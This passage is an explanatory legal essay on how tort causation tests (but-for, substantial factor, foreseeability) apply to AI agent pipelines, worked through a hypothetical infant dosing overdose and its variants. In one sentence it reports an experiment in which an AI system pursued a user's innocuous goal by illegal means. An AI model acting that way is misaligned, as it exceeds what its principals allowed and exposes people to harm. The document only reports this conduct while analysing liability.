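# Causal contribution thresholds in law applied to multi-step AI agent pipelines

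## Legal causation and the parts of an agent pipeline

Causation is the link between a person's conduct and a harm, and a claimant usually has to prove it before a court will order that person to pay. The link is easy to see when a driver hits a pedestrian, but much harder to see when the harm comes from an agent pipeline, a sequence of model calls, tool calls and human approvals that together produce one outcome. Different firms often provide different parts of a pipeline, and each can blame the others. Judges and legislators have devised several tests of causation, which can lead to different conclusions about the same pipeline.

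### Negligence and its two causal questions

Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a Legal Statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published in July 2026. According to Whittaker, negligence is the main route to compensation for harm from AI in England where no contract settles the matter. Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with carelessness. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2022) listed its elements as a duty to conform to a standard of conduct, a failure to conform to it, proximate cause, and damages. This means that the defendant owed other people some care, took too little, and thereby did damage. The standard is how an imaginary careful person would have behaved. In California, for example, jurors have to decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation, according to a jury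 instruction quoted in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

The word "thereby" covers two questions. One is whether the conduct made a difference, which lawyers call cause in fact. The other is whether the defendant ought to answer for that kind of harm, and the newer American name for this is scope of liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law that state courts may adopt or refuse, separates the two. *The "New" Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) sets out the Restatement's text, under which conduct is a factual cause when the harm would not have occurred without it, and liability is limited to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

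The Iowa Supreme Court's *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) illustrates the second question. Wind blew a dismantled trampoline from a yard onto a gravel road, and a motorist lost control of his car when he encountered it. Cause in fact seems clear, but the trial court ended the case before trial, partly because it found that the owners' conduct was not a "proximate cause" of the crash. The Supreme Court reversed and adopted what the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts “Risk Standard” For Determining Proximate Cause* calls the risk standard. Under this standard, jurors consider the range of harms that the conduct risked and whether the injury came from any of them.

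A later Iowa case, which Reynolds and Scales recount, reached the opposite result. A fire destroyed goods that Deere & Company kept in a warehouse the defendant had inspected. Deere argued that it would never have moved in had it known the building's true condition. That is a factual link of a sort between the inspection and the loss, but the court asked whether moving in had increased the risk to the goods. It found no evidence that the defendant had caused the loss and reversed a $39.5 million verdict.

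Many courts still use "proximate cause" to mean scope of liability, or to cover both that and factual causation. Open Casebook, following a note in the Restatement, treats the term as a misnomer because the issue is responsibility, and the liable person's act is often not the nearest one to the injury. English lawyers make a similar distinction in different terms. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, starts with factual causation and then considers whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the conduct. The exact mechanism need not be foreseeable. If a cleaning robot injures an infant and nobody can work out why, it may be enough that a robot sharing a home with an infant could foreseeably injure it in some way.

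The claimant must prove causation on the balance of probabilities (in American terms, a preponderance of the evidence), meaning that the link is more likely than not. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, the same requirement applies even to toxic substances, where factual causation is notoriously hard to show. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that some legal systems require close to ninety per cent, so the common-law standard is fairly favourable to claimants. Under the ordinary rule, a claimant can recover in full at 51 per cent but gets nothing at 49 per cent.

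### A dosing error

Each model call, tool call or human act in a pipeline is a step. A sign-off is a human approval required before the pipeline can continue, and the trace is the log of the steps with their inputs and outputs. Many pipelines also have an orchestrator, an agent that distributes tasks to other, specialised agents (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*).

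Suppose a hospital uses a pipeline to prepare medicine orders. An extraction model, which pulls figures from a baby's records, reads the baby's weight as 84 kg instead of 8.4 kg. A dosing model multiplies the weight by 10 mg per kilogram and orders 840 mg instead of 84 mg. A checking tool compares the order with a table of ages and weights, but the table is out of date and the tool raises no flag. A pharmacist approves the order within seconds. The baby receives ten times the right dose and is harmed.

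Let E stand for the misreading, K for the checking tool's silence, P for the pharmacist's approval and H for the harm. Each is either true or false, and

H = E and K and P.

The baby is harmed only if all three happen, which is one of the eight possible combinations of the letters. The dosing model has no letter because it calculated correctly from the number it received. Arguably, whoever built it should have made it reject an 84 kg baby, but in the equation, that safeguard is part of the checking tool's job. The equation is a simplification, since in a real hospital someone might override a flag, or a nurse might notice the size of the dose.

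### From steps to people

E, K and P cannot be defendants because an AI system has no legal personality. The Law Commission therefore asks whether a person connected with the system caused the harm. Nor can anyone be vicariously liable for the system, as an employer can be for an employee, because vicarious liability requires wrongdoing by another legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce kept to this view in its final Statement. In California, the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the causal tests are unchanged.

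Five parties might have to answer for the overdose.

| Possible defendant | Connection with the pipeline | Carelessness a claimant might allege |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Built the extraction model | Released it without testing how it reads decimal points |
| Pipeline vendor | Joined the models and tools together | Let a weight pass without comparing it with earlier records |
| Tool vendor | Supplied the checking tool | Shipped an outdated table |
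| Hospital | Chose, configured and ran the pipeline | Ignored an update, or gave pharmacists no time to read orders |
| Pharmacist | Gave the sign-off | Approved the order without reading it |

The steps do not match the defendants one to one. Both the tool vendor and the hospital may be responsible for K, and the hospital may also be responsible for P. Claims against some of the five defendants may also fail before a court considers causation, because those defendants owed the baby no duty. The Law Commission thinks a healthcare provider likely owes its patients a duty of care, but finds it much less clear whether firms further up the supply chain do. According to Whittaker, the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

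The hospital may be in a different position from the rest. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that deploys an outside developer's diagnostic tool. Because the trust has taken on responsibility for the patient's care, it cannot avoid liability by blaming a defect in the tool. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty, and according to Mishcon de Reya, the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

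In an ordinary negligence claim, however, it is not enough to connect a person with a step and the step with the harm. Ramakrishnan explains that the claimant must show that the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct, and not some other aspect of it, was responsible. Scholars call this tortious-aspect causation. Had the developer never built the extraction model, this overdose would not have happened, but building the model was not careless. If the carelessness lay in skipping a round of tests, the claimant has to show that the tests would have kept the baby safe, perhaps because the developer would have found the fault and fixed it. (What exactly to imagine in place of the careless conduct is the choice of baseline.)

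This is where the standard of proof bites, because, as Herbosch notes, even a well-designed and properly trained agent sometimes errs. Suppose that, on records like the baby's, the untested model misplaces the decimal point 10 times in 1,000. If the missing tests would have cut that to 2 in 1,000, they would have prevented eight of every ten such errors, and the claimant is comfortably past the halfway mark. If they would have cut it only to 8 in 1,000, they would have prevented two in ten, and the claim against the developer fails. The carelessness and the overdose are identical in both versions. (The arithmetic assumes that testing removes errors without adding new ones, and that nothing else marks out this baby's record.)

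Ramakrishnan describes the law professor Gabriel Weil's argument that the opacity of AI models may make this kind of proof difficult, and that developers should therefore be liable without fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the burden before. For instance, when a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, judges have presumed that the injured person would have heeded a warning. That is a fair point about warnings, but very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so it is not yet clear whether judges will be as generous about a missing software test.

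### Why a single-agent analysis falls short

So far the hospital has known what it was running. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that the liability rules now taking shape depend on this knowledge. They assume that one firm develops a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. But an orchestrator can pick specialist agents from several companies during a task, in which case no human has chosen the combination.

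In a variant of the dosing example, an orchestrator selects the checking tool from an online directory each time an order comes in. The hospital may not know which tool it used that night. Product liability law has rules for component parts, but Srinivasan observes that they presuppose fixed components, and it is unclear whether the orchestrator's developer counts as the assembler of a product whose parts it never specified. An employer's liability for its agents depends on someone having authorised the act, and here the chain of authority ends at the orchestrator. The Californian statute bars the defence that the AI did it, but does not settle which of several companies loses that defence. If nobody logged the exchanges between the orchestrator and the tool, the claimant will struggle to show whose agent went wrong.

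Gabison and Xian object that holding the orchestrator's owner liable for everything would give the makers of the subordinate agents no reason to improve them. They expect that courts unable to separate the causes will fall back on joint and several liability, which lets the claimant recover the whole loss from any one of the parties. Their analysis is a forecast based on hypotheticals and known traits of language models.

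Others are less worried. The Law Commission points out that long supply chains are not new, citing *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the classic negligence case in which a ginger beer producer had to answer for a snail in a bottle sold by a retailer. Herbosch thinks tort law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce considers the causal problems of AI no more severe than those in other fields, and no different in kind.

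These positions conflict less than they seem to. The calmer writers are mostly defending the principles of negligence, which nothing in Srinivasan's post refutes. Srinivasan's strongest point is about evidence, and the proposed remedy is a practical one, a compulsory record of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. Both would help a great deal, but good records would not solve the whole problem. The original dosing example has a fixed set of parts and known suppliers, and a causal test can still fail on it even if we assume a perfect trace.

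### Four difficulties

Duplication is perhaps the most familiar of these problems. Suppose the pipeline runs three extraction models and takes the majority reading, and all three wrongly return 84 kg. Correcting any one of them would still leave a majority for 84 kg. A court that asks whether the harm would have happened without each misreading would therefore answer yes every time and conclude that none of the three caused the overdose, which is absurd. The problem is mild if one firm supplied all three models, because the court can look at that firm's conduct as a whole, but serious if each model came from a different firm.

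An engineer can also divide a step at will, setting up the extraction as a single call or as four calls that find the weight field, read the digits, place the decimal point and pass the number on. The baby gets the same dose either way, but the misreading is one of three contributions to the harm in the first layout, and the misplaced decimal point is one of six in the second. Any test based on how large a part a step played risks measuring the engineer's layout, and a vendor could shrink its apparent share by cutting its work into smaller pieces.

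Gabison and Xian list instability among the known traits of language models, meaning that a model may behave differently from one trial to the next when given the same prompt. The extraction model might read the baby's record correctly on seven runs out of ten. There would then be more than one possible answer to what would have happened had the developer taken more care, but a court applying the ordinary rule would still have to say yes or no.

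The last difficulty is how to treat an approval that may have involved no review. The trace records P, the pharmacist's sign-off, a few seconds after the order arrived. Anyone who read an order for 840 mg for a baby would probably have stopped it, so the approval looks like an obvious cause. But if the pharmacist clears every order without reading it, this one would have gone through whatever it contained. It is then unclear whether the cause was the approval, the missing review, or the hospital's decision to rely on a review that it left no time for. The answer matters to the other defendants because each will want to argue that the pharmacist's act was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

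## The but-for test applied to a chain of steps

Courts usually use the but-for test to decide factual causation. Under this test, conduct is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers have criticised the test for decades, but Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, calls it "remarkably persistent" and thinks it still largely defines what legal systems mean by factual causation.

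To apply the test to the dosing example, we change one letter at a time in H = E and K and P. If the extraction model reads 8.4 kg, E is false, the order is for 84 mg and the baby is unharmed. If the checking tool flags the order (and, as the equation assumes, someone acts on the flag), K is false and nobody gives the dose. If the pharmacist refuses the order, P is false and again nobody gives the dose. So the misreading, the missing flag and the approval are each a but-for cause of the whole overdose. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes, and accepted that events often have several but-for causes.

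But the list is much longer than three. The baby would also have escaped the overdose if the dosing model had not multiplied 84 by 10, if the doctor had prescribed a different drug, or if the hospital's network had gone down that evening. The multiplication, the prescription and the working network are therefore but-for causes too, and the equation leaves them out only because nobody would complain about them.

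The test also does not rank the causes it identifies. Edelman (2015), in *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, discusses *March v Stramare*, an Australian case in which a drunk, speeding motorist hit a truck that its driver had parked at night in the centre lane of a six-lane road. The carelessness of both drivers was necessary for the crash, so both satisfy the test, even though the motorist behaved far worse.

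Ordinary people seem to rank causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a person set an innocuous goal and an AI system pursued it by illegal means. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the person. Under the but-for test, both are equally causes, assuming that the AI would have done nothing illegal without the goal. A court that wants to distinguish between their contributions has to do so later, when it considers scope of liability or apportionment.

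### Why "results from" means but-for

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Burrage v. United States* (2014) shows why judges apply the but-for test even when it helps a wrongdoer. Joshua Banka died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Under a federal statute, a dealer faces at least twenty years in prison if death "results from" use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

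The Supreme Court reversed, giving "results from" its ordinary meaning. It used baseball as an example. If a team wins 1–0 on a first-inning home run, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run, even though it also resulted from good pitching and much else. If the team wins 5–2, hardly anyone would say the victory resulted from that home run. Congress could have written "contributes to" but did not. The Court also thought the government's alternative was too vague for criminal law. One expert had said that death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin, and the Court wondered whether a drug would count if it made death 50, 15 or 5 per cent more likely.

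The pattern in the baseball scores can easily arise in a pipeline. Suppose a bank freezes an account whenever the risk scores from several models add up to 50 or more, and a faulty model wrongly adds 15 points. If the total is 60, the fault is a but-for cause of the freeze, because the total would otherwise have been 45. If the total is 90, the fault is not a but-for cause, because the total would still have been 75 without it. Whether the same fault is a but-for cause therefore depends entirely on the other models' scores.

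*Burrage* is a criminal case, not a negligence case, and the Court relied partly on the rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Its account of ordinary English should carry over to other statutes with similar wording, but a legislature can choose different words. If two attackers independently inflict fatal wounds at the same moment, neither is a but-for cause of the death, yet courts generally hold both liable. The Court left open whether to accept that rule and didn't need to decide, since no expert thought the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

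### The choice of baseline

So far, "without the misreading" has meant "with a correct reading", but a court could choose a different baseline, and that choice can change the answer.

*Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) sets out four steps for negligence. A court identifies the injury, identifies the allegedly careless conduct, imagines that conduct corrected only enough to be careful, with everything else unchanged, and asks whether the injury would then probably have been avoided. With a speeding driver, the court imagines the same journey at a safe speed. If the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway, the speeding was not a cause, even though the pedestrian would have been unharmed if the driver had stayed at home.

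Suppose that the decimal point on the baby's record was very faint, and that the untested extraction model always misses points as faint as this. Here are three baselines, with invented error rates:

| Baseline | What happens with this record | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs the extraction step | The dosing model receives no weight, so there is no order | Yes |
| The developer tests and corrects the model with due care | The model reads such records correctly 8 times in 10 | Yes, on the balance of probabilities |
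| The hospital uses a rival model | The rival misreads such records 6 times in 10 | No, because the overdose would probably have happened anyway |

The court wants to know what would have happened with this record, so the rival's average error rate is the wrong figure to use, even if the rival misreads only one record in 1,000.

The right baseline depends on who the defendant is and what they allegedly did wrong. If the claimant says the developer skipped its tests, the court should imagine a tested model. If the claimant says the hospital bought the model without comparing it with others, the court should imagine whatever a careful hospital would have bought, which may be the rival. The developer's carelessness can therefore be a but-for cause of a misreading when the hospital's is not.

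Removing the step entirely is rarely the right baseline in negligence, because almost every part of a working chain then counts as a cause, including the dosing model that calculated correctly. It is still a natural choice for engineers. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose measuring an agent's effect by suppressing that agent and replaying the rest of the run. They observe that in a serial pipeline, where each agent depends on the one before, this method may show that every agent could have averted the harm. It helps identify which agents the outcome depended on, but it does not establish for a court whether anyone's carelessness made a difference.

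Correcting conduct only as far as necessary, in Robertson's phrase, protects defendants. Suppose a careful tool vendor would update its dosage table every quarter, but this vendor has not updated its table for a year. The entry that would have caught the baby's overdose was published two weeks before the overdose, after the last quarterly update was due. A careful vendor's table would have lacked it too, so the year of neglect was not a but-for cause of this harm.

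### When nobody acts

The checking tool's failure to raise an alert is an omission, and so is the pharmacist's failure to read the order. Courts apply the same test to omissions as to acts. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Delligatti v. United States* (2025), the majority used the example of parents who refuse to feed a young child. The child would not have starved but for their choice, so the parents caused the death as much as if they had poisoned the child. Two Justices dissented, but their disagreement was about whether an omission can involve the "use of physical force".

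An omission counts as a cause only if the person had a duty to act. Otherwise the causes would include everyone in the hospital who could have looked at the order and did not. The court also needs a baseline for what would have happened without the omission, and that baseline differs for the pharmacist's two failings. Withholding approval would certainly have stopped the dose. But if the complaint is that the pharmacist did not read the order, the court has to imagine a pharmacist who reads it with reasonable care and then decides whether to approve it. The failure to check is a cause only if a proper check would probably have caught the error.

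Whether a careful pharmacist would have caught the error may depend on the screen. If it shows that the patient is eight months old, a careful pharmacist would almost certainly notice that 840 mg is far too much. If it shows only the drug, a weight of 84 kg and the dose, the dose fits the weight, and a careful pharmacist might well approve it. In that case, failing to read the order changed nothing, unless reasonable care also meant opening the baby's full record. The claimant might do better to sue the hospital for using a screen that omitted the patient's age.

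Robertson gives a similar example from product liability. A man hurts himself by using a product dangerously and sues the manufacturer for not warning him. If he admits that he would not have read a warning, he will probably lose, however badly the manufacturer behaved.

### Three models that make the same mistake

The test runs into trouble with the three extraction models that vote by majority and all read 84 kg. Suppose each comes from a different firm. Let E1, E2 and E3 stand for the three misreadings and V for a wrong majority. Then

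V = (E1 and E2) or (E1 and E3) or (E2 and E3)

H = V and K and P.

| Imagined change | Readings (kg) | Majority | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84, 84, 84 | 84 | Yes |
| Any one model reads correctly | 8.4, 84, 84 | 84 | Yes |
| Any two models read correctly | 8.4, 8.4, 84 | 8.4 | No |

No single misreading is a but-for cause, although correcting any two would have saved the baby. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and the harm would still have happened if any one of them had been absent.

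Two consequences seem especially hard to defend. First, the third firm's mistake lets the first two firms escape liability under this test. If the third model had read the weight correctly, each of the other two misreadings would have been a but-for cause, because correcting either would have changed the majority. Second, K and P still pass the test, since a flag or a refusal would have prevented the dose. The tool vendor, the hospital and the pharmacist therefore remain exposed to liability, while the three firms that got the weight wrong can each say that their error made no difference.

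The rule for two fatal wounds does not quite fit either, because each wound was enough to kill, whereas a single misreading would have been outvoted. A closer precedent is *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904 that Robertson describes. Twenty-six mill owners each put a trivial amount of pollution into a creek, and together they made it useless. The court held them liable by treating them as if they had acted together, partly because each knew what the others were doing. That reasoning would be harder to apply to three developers who may not know which other models the hospital uses.

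A claimant could also describe the event differently. Edelman points out that the Supreme Court in *Burrage* took the event to be the use of heroin. If the event had been the use of any prohibited drugs, it would have passed the but-for test. Likewise, "the extraction stage returned 84 kg" is a but-for cause of the overdose even though no one model's reading is. This description works well if all three models inherited the fault from one firm's base model, because that firm's carelessness can then explain the whole vote. If the firms and their faults are independent, it gives no reason why any particular firm should pay.

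Overdetermination can also come from omissions. Suppose the screen hides the baby's age, so the pharmacist relies entirely on the checking tool but clicks through every order. The pharmacist would have ignored any flag from the tool, but the tool raised none, so watching for flags would not have helped either. Neither failing is therefore a but-for cause. *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, an Alabama case from 1928, was very similar. A company carelessly rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver carelessly failed to press the brake pedal. The court's reasoning would have excused both the company and the driver.

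Robertson reports that the torts scholar William Prosser thought this badly wrong. Prosser suggested that each wrongdoer should pay for destroying the victim's claim against the other. If the car's brakes had worked, for example, the victim could have sued the driver. The solution is ingenious, but few scholars and even fewer courts have adopted it.

### A backup that never runs

Now suppose the hospital has a main extraction model and a fallback from another firm, which runs only if the main model returns nothing usable. The main model returns 84 kg, so the fallback doesn't run, but it would also have returned 84 kg.

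Let A mean that the main model returns 84 kg, F that it returns nothing usable, and B that the fallback would return 84 kg if called. Then the dosing model receives the wrong weight if

A or (F and B),

and the baby is harmed if K and P are also true. In the actual run, A and B are true and F is false. If we remove the main model's call, A becomes false and F becomes true, the fallback runs, and the baby is harmed all the same. The main model's misreading is therefore not a but-for cause on this baseline. Nor is the fallback's flaw, because the fallback did nothing.

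This is preemption, in which one cause produces the harm and prevents a backup that would otherwise have produced it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the case of a man who is both stabbed and poisoned. Without the stabbing he would die of the poison, and vice versa, so changing one thing at a time never changes the outcome. Preemption is in one way a worse problem for the but-for test than overdetermination. People may reasonably disagree about what each of three wrong votes contributed, but here it is obvious that the main model supplied the wrong weight and the fallback did not.

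However, the result depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for the main model | Does the fallback run? | Weight used | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 8.4 kg | No | 8.4 kg | No |
| Returns an error | Yes | 84 kg | Yes |
| Is absent | Yes | 84 kg | Yes |

If due care would have produced a correct reading, the misreading is a straightforward but-for cause and the fallback is irrelevant. The problem arises only if due care would have meant handing the task to the fallback, which is quite plausible. A claimant might say that the developer should have made the model return an error instead of guessing when a decimal point is unclear. The developer can then answer that the fallback would have guessed wrong as well.

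### Retries, ensembles and parallel reviewers

Engineers build these structures on purpose. An ensemble runs several models on the same input and combines their answers, which can cause overdetermination when the models share a flaw. A retry calls a model again after a failure, which creates a possible preempted backup. Retries are usually easier for a court because both calls go to the same model. If better training would have corrected both calls, the developer's carelessness is a but-for cause even if neither call is.

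When reviewers work in parallel, whether each one's failure is a but-for cause depends on how their decisions combine. If two pharmacists must both approve an order and both do so carelessly, each failure is a but-for cause, because either pharmacist could have stopped the order by reading it properly. If one approval is enough and both approve at once, neither failure is a but-for cause, because the other approval would have released the order. If the first approval removes the order from the queue, the second pharmacist never sees it and is a preempted backup, assuming he or she would have approved it too. Adding required approvals therefore creates more but-for causes, while adding alternative routes to approval can leave none.

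Sardianos and colleagues find the same pattern in their proposed measure, where the effect of suppressing any one agent falls to nearly zero when others can take over its work. Du and Chen (2026) add in *Audita* that tools for diagnosing failures in multi-agent systems typically identify a single culprit. This misdescribes harms that are overdetermined or preempted, or that result from an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt.

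### The case for keeping the test

Despite these criticisms, most courts still start with the but-for test, and there are good reasons to keep it. The test matches how people usually think about particular events. As Robertson says, "Did I wake you?" means "Would you have gone on sleeping if I hadn't dropped my shoe?" Judges and jurors use it every day without much difficulty. It also gives defendants a principled protection, because a careless person does not have to pay for a loss that would have happened anyway.

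The but-for test also has the advantage that its result does not depend on how an engineer divides up the work in a pipeline. Whether extraction takes one call or four, a correct reading would have prevented the overdose, so the developer is equally a cause in both cases.

Edelman makes perhaps the strongest argument for the but-for test. He argues that causation should mean only necessity, and that in cases of duplicate causes the law should openly make an exception and impose liability without causation. Judges would then have to explain why a defendant should be liable for something that would have happened anyway. The "common sense" approach that Australian courts used after *March v Stramare* let judges skip that explanation, and Edelman notes that people seldom share the same common-sense view in hard cases. Critics can fairly reply that it is strange to say that none of three wrong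 votes caused the result. But a court following Edelman's approach could still hold all three firms liable, so the disagreement is partly about whether to describe that as liability without causation.

Courts can sometimes use evidence to answer the but-for question. Mandagere reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that experts may be able to fill gaps in the evidence by running experiments, which would help a court work out what a different model would have done.

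The case for the but-for test assumes that exceptions are rare, which may not be true of agent pipelines. In *Burrage*, the Supreme Court described independent sufficient causes as rare, and in stabbings and shootings they no doubt are. But pipelines have backups by design, and models trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes. If so, exceptions could come up often enough that courts need a settled rule for them, such as the American "substantial factor" test.

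## The three uses of "substantial factor"

American courts use the phrase "substantial factor" for three different rules. In some cases, where either of two causes would have done the harm alone, it replaces the but-for test. In others it is an extra requirement that lets off defendants whose conduct was necessary for the harm but seems to have contributed too little. In asbestos cases it makes causation easier to prove, since a sick worker can win without showing that they would have stayed healthy but for one company's product. Judges do not always say which rule they are applying, and the three can lead to different results for the same pipeline.

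### Fires that merge

Jacob Anderson alleged that sparks from a railway engine started a fire in a Minnesota bog near his land in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, the day large fires swept the north-east of the state, then flared up and burned his property. The railway replied that other fires it had not started would have burned everything anyway, which is a complete defence under the but-for test.

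In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920), the trial judge told the jurors that if a greater fire had swept over the bog fire, the railway was liable only if the bog fire was still a "material or substantial factor" in the damage. The jurors awarded Anderson $2,162.83, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the award. The court reasoned that if two railways' fires merge, both railways are liable even though either fire would have been enough to cause the damage. It refused to let a railway escape liability merely because nobody knew who started the other fire. A state statute already made railways liable for such fires regardless of fault, but the court thought the result would be the same without it.

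The First Restatement of Torts adopted the phrase in 1934, and the Second kept it in 1965. Under section 431 of the Second, careless conduct is a legal cause of harm if it is a substantial factor in bringing the harm about and no other rule of law relieves the actor of liability. Section 432 requires but-for causation except where two forces are "actively operating" and each is sufficient by itself to cause the harm, as in the merged fires. The Texas Supreme Court's *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation* (2014) discusses section 432 at length.

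The exception does not arise in the original dosing example because nothing is duplicated. It would fit a pipeline where two pharmacists approve the overdose at the same moment and either approval alone is enough. It does not quite fit the voting variant, where three firms' models all read 84 kg, because no single misreading was enough on its own.

The exception also does not cover the fallback model that never runs, because the fallback was not "actively operating". On a literal reading of section 432, the main model's developer therefore escapes liability if due care would only have passed the task to an equally faulty fallback.

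### How much is enough

Even in Anderson's trial, jurors could take "substantial" to mean either that the bog fire really did burn the property, whatever else was burning, or that the fire was large enough to count. The Second Restatement allowed the latter meaning. A comment on section 431 explains that being a but-for cause is not enough, because jurors should use "cause" in its popular sense, which includes an idea of responsibility. Section 433 lists considerations for deciding whether a factor is substantial.

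| Consideration in section 433 | How it might apply to the overdose |
|---|---|
| The number of other contributing factors, and how much effect they had | The more steps that failed, the smaller each failure looks |
| Whether the conduct set off a force that kept operating until the harm, or left a situation that was harmless until something else acted on it | The wrong weight passed straight through the pipeline, whereas the outdated table hurt nobody until a wrong order reached it |
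| Lapse of time | The developer may have skipped its tests a year earlier, but the pharmacist approved the order shortly before the dose |

Counting the other failures makes every defendant's part look smaller. The question about continuing force favours the tool vendor over the developer of the extraction model, while lapse of time favours the developer over the pharmacist. The effect of time seems hard to justify. Delay may matter for a fire, which can burn out, but an untested model that misreads faint decimal points will misread them just as often a year later.

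The extra requirement benefits companies that get sued. In a brief to the Texas court in *Bostic*, the manufacturer Honeywell argued that Texas claimants must satisfy both the but-for test and the substantial-factor test, and that courts elsewhere had misread the Second Restatement when they dropped the but-for test. Honeywell had a good point about the Restatement's text, which requires a substantial factor to be a but-for cause and something more, except where section 432 provides otherwise.

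### When nobody can trace the fibre

Charles Rutherford worked at a California naval shipyard for 40 years and died of lung cancer in 1988. Three months before his death he sued 19 makers and distributors of asbestos products, and his wife and daughter continued the case. One of the companies, Owens-Illinois, had made Kaylo, an insulation the shipyard used extensively. Scientists did not know how such cancers develop. They might develop cumulatively, with every significant exposure playing a part, or they might start from a single fibre or group of fibres that nobody can identify. Either way, the family could not show that Rutherford would have lived if the shipyard had never bought Kaylo.

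In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the Supreme Court of California decided that the family could prove causation by showing, to a reasonable medical probability, that exposure to Kaylo, the defendant's asbestos insulation, contributed substantially to the total dose of asbestos and hence to the risk of cancer. They did not have to prove that fibers from Kaylo actually caused the cancer. Jurors still call the product a substantial factor in causing the illness, but the evidence only has to connect it with the risk of the illness.

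Other courts have been stricter. Under a popular test from *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning* (1986), a federal appeal decision, the claimant must show regular contact with one particular product, over a long period and close to where he or she worked. The presence of the defendant's product somewhere in the workplace is not enough. *The Insubstantiality of the "Substantial Factor" Test for Causation* (Powers, Sanders and Green, 2008) describes this test and criticises both it and *Rutherford*.

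Texas courts also require numbers. Timothy Bostic had helped his father mix and sand drywall compound from the age of five, and later worked at a glass plant that used a great deal of asbestos. He died of mesothelioma at about 40. A jury attributed 75 per cent of the causation to Georgia-Pacific, which made the compound, and awarded the family about $11.6 million. The Texas Supreme Court held that the family did not have to prove but-for causation, but ruled against them because they had not established the dose. It held that a claimant without direct proof of causation needs reliable scientific evidence that the defendant's product more than doubled the risk of the disease.

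The court explained the doubling with an example. Suppose 6 in 1,000 people get a disease without taking a drug. If 9 in 1,000 who take it get the disease, most of those 9 would probably have become ill anyway. If more than 12 do, the drug is probably responsible for any given case. With a single source of risk, this is the but-for test in statistical form. But the court added that even a doubling might not be enough if, for instance, another source had raised the risk 10,000-fold.

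California law is more favorable to claimants. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), a model jury instruction with notes on the case law, cites a decision that lets an expert testify that every exposure contributes to the risk of mesothelioma and lets jurors decide whether they agree. The Texas court rejected that theory as illogical. It asked why a defendant's dose of 2 should count as a cause when added to a background dose of 5, if a background dose of 20 does not count as one.

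Most pipeline failures differ from this because one can usually tell from the trace which model misread the weight. The analogy is much closer for causes that precede the run. Suppose an extraction model trained on clean data would misread 2 records in 1,000. Three vendors carelessly supplied mislabelled training examples that together raise the rate to 10 in 1,000, and nobody can tell whose examples led to the error on the baby's record.

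| Data vendor | Misreadings added per 1,000 | But-for cause, on the balance of probabilities? | More than doubles the risk, as in Texas? | More than a negligible contribution to risk, as in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No, because it explains only half of the 10 | Yes, from 2 to 7 | Yes |
| B | 2 | No | No, from 2 to exactly 4 | Yes |
| C | 1 | No | No, from 2 to 3 | Probably |

The figures assume that the three effects add up. None of the three vendors counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though their mistakes together account for eight of every ten misreadings. The largest contributor counts as a cause under the Texas approach, and all three vendors probably do under the Californian approach.

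A claimant probably could not use either approach today. The Judicial Council of California directs judges to give the asbestos instruction only for claims of asbestos-related disease. The Texas case also concerned asbestos, and the court relied on decades of medical research. To extend either rule to training data, a court would have to decide that mislabelled records are comparable to asbestos fibres, and it would need measured error rates.

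### California's jury instruction

Outside asbestos cases, California uses the same phrase for a test that usually requires but-for causation. It got there in two stages.

In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the Supreme Court of California had to choose between two standard jury instructions on causation, one using the but-for test and the other using "substantial factor". A 12-year-old boy had drowned in a lake, and the jury found that the defendants were negligent but that their negligence did not cause his death. The court disapproved the but-for instruction by six votes to one. Justice Kennard dissented, objecting that the majority had discarded an instruction judges had used for some 50 years and had left a committee to work out a replacement. In *Rutherford*, the same court called the substantial-factor standard the clearer rule because it includes the but-for test and also deals with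 duplicate causes.

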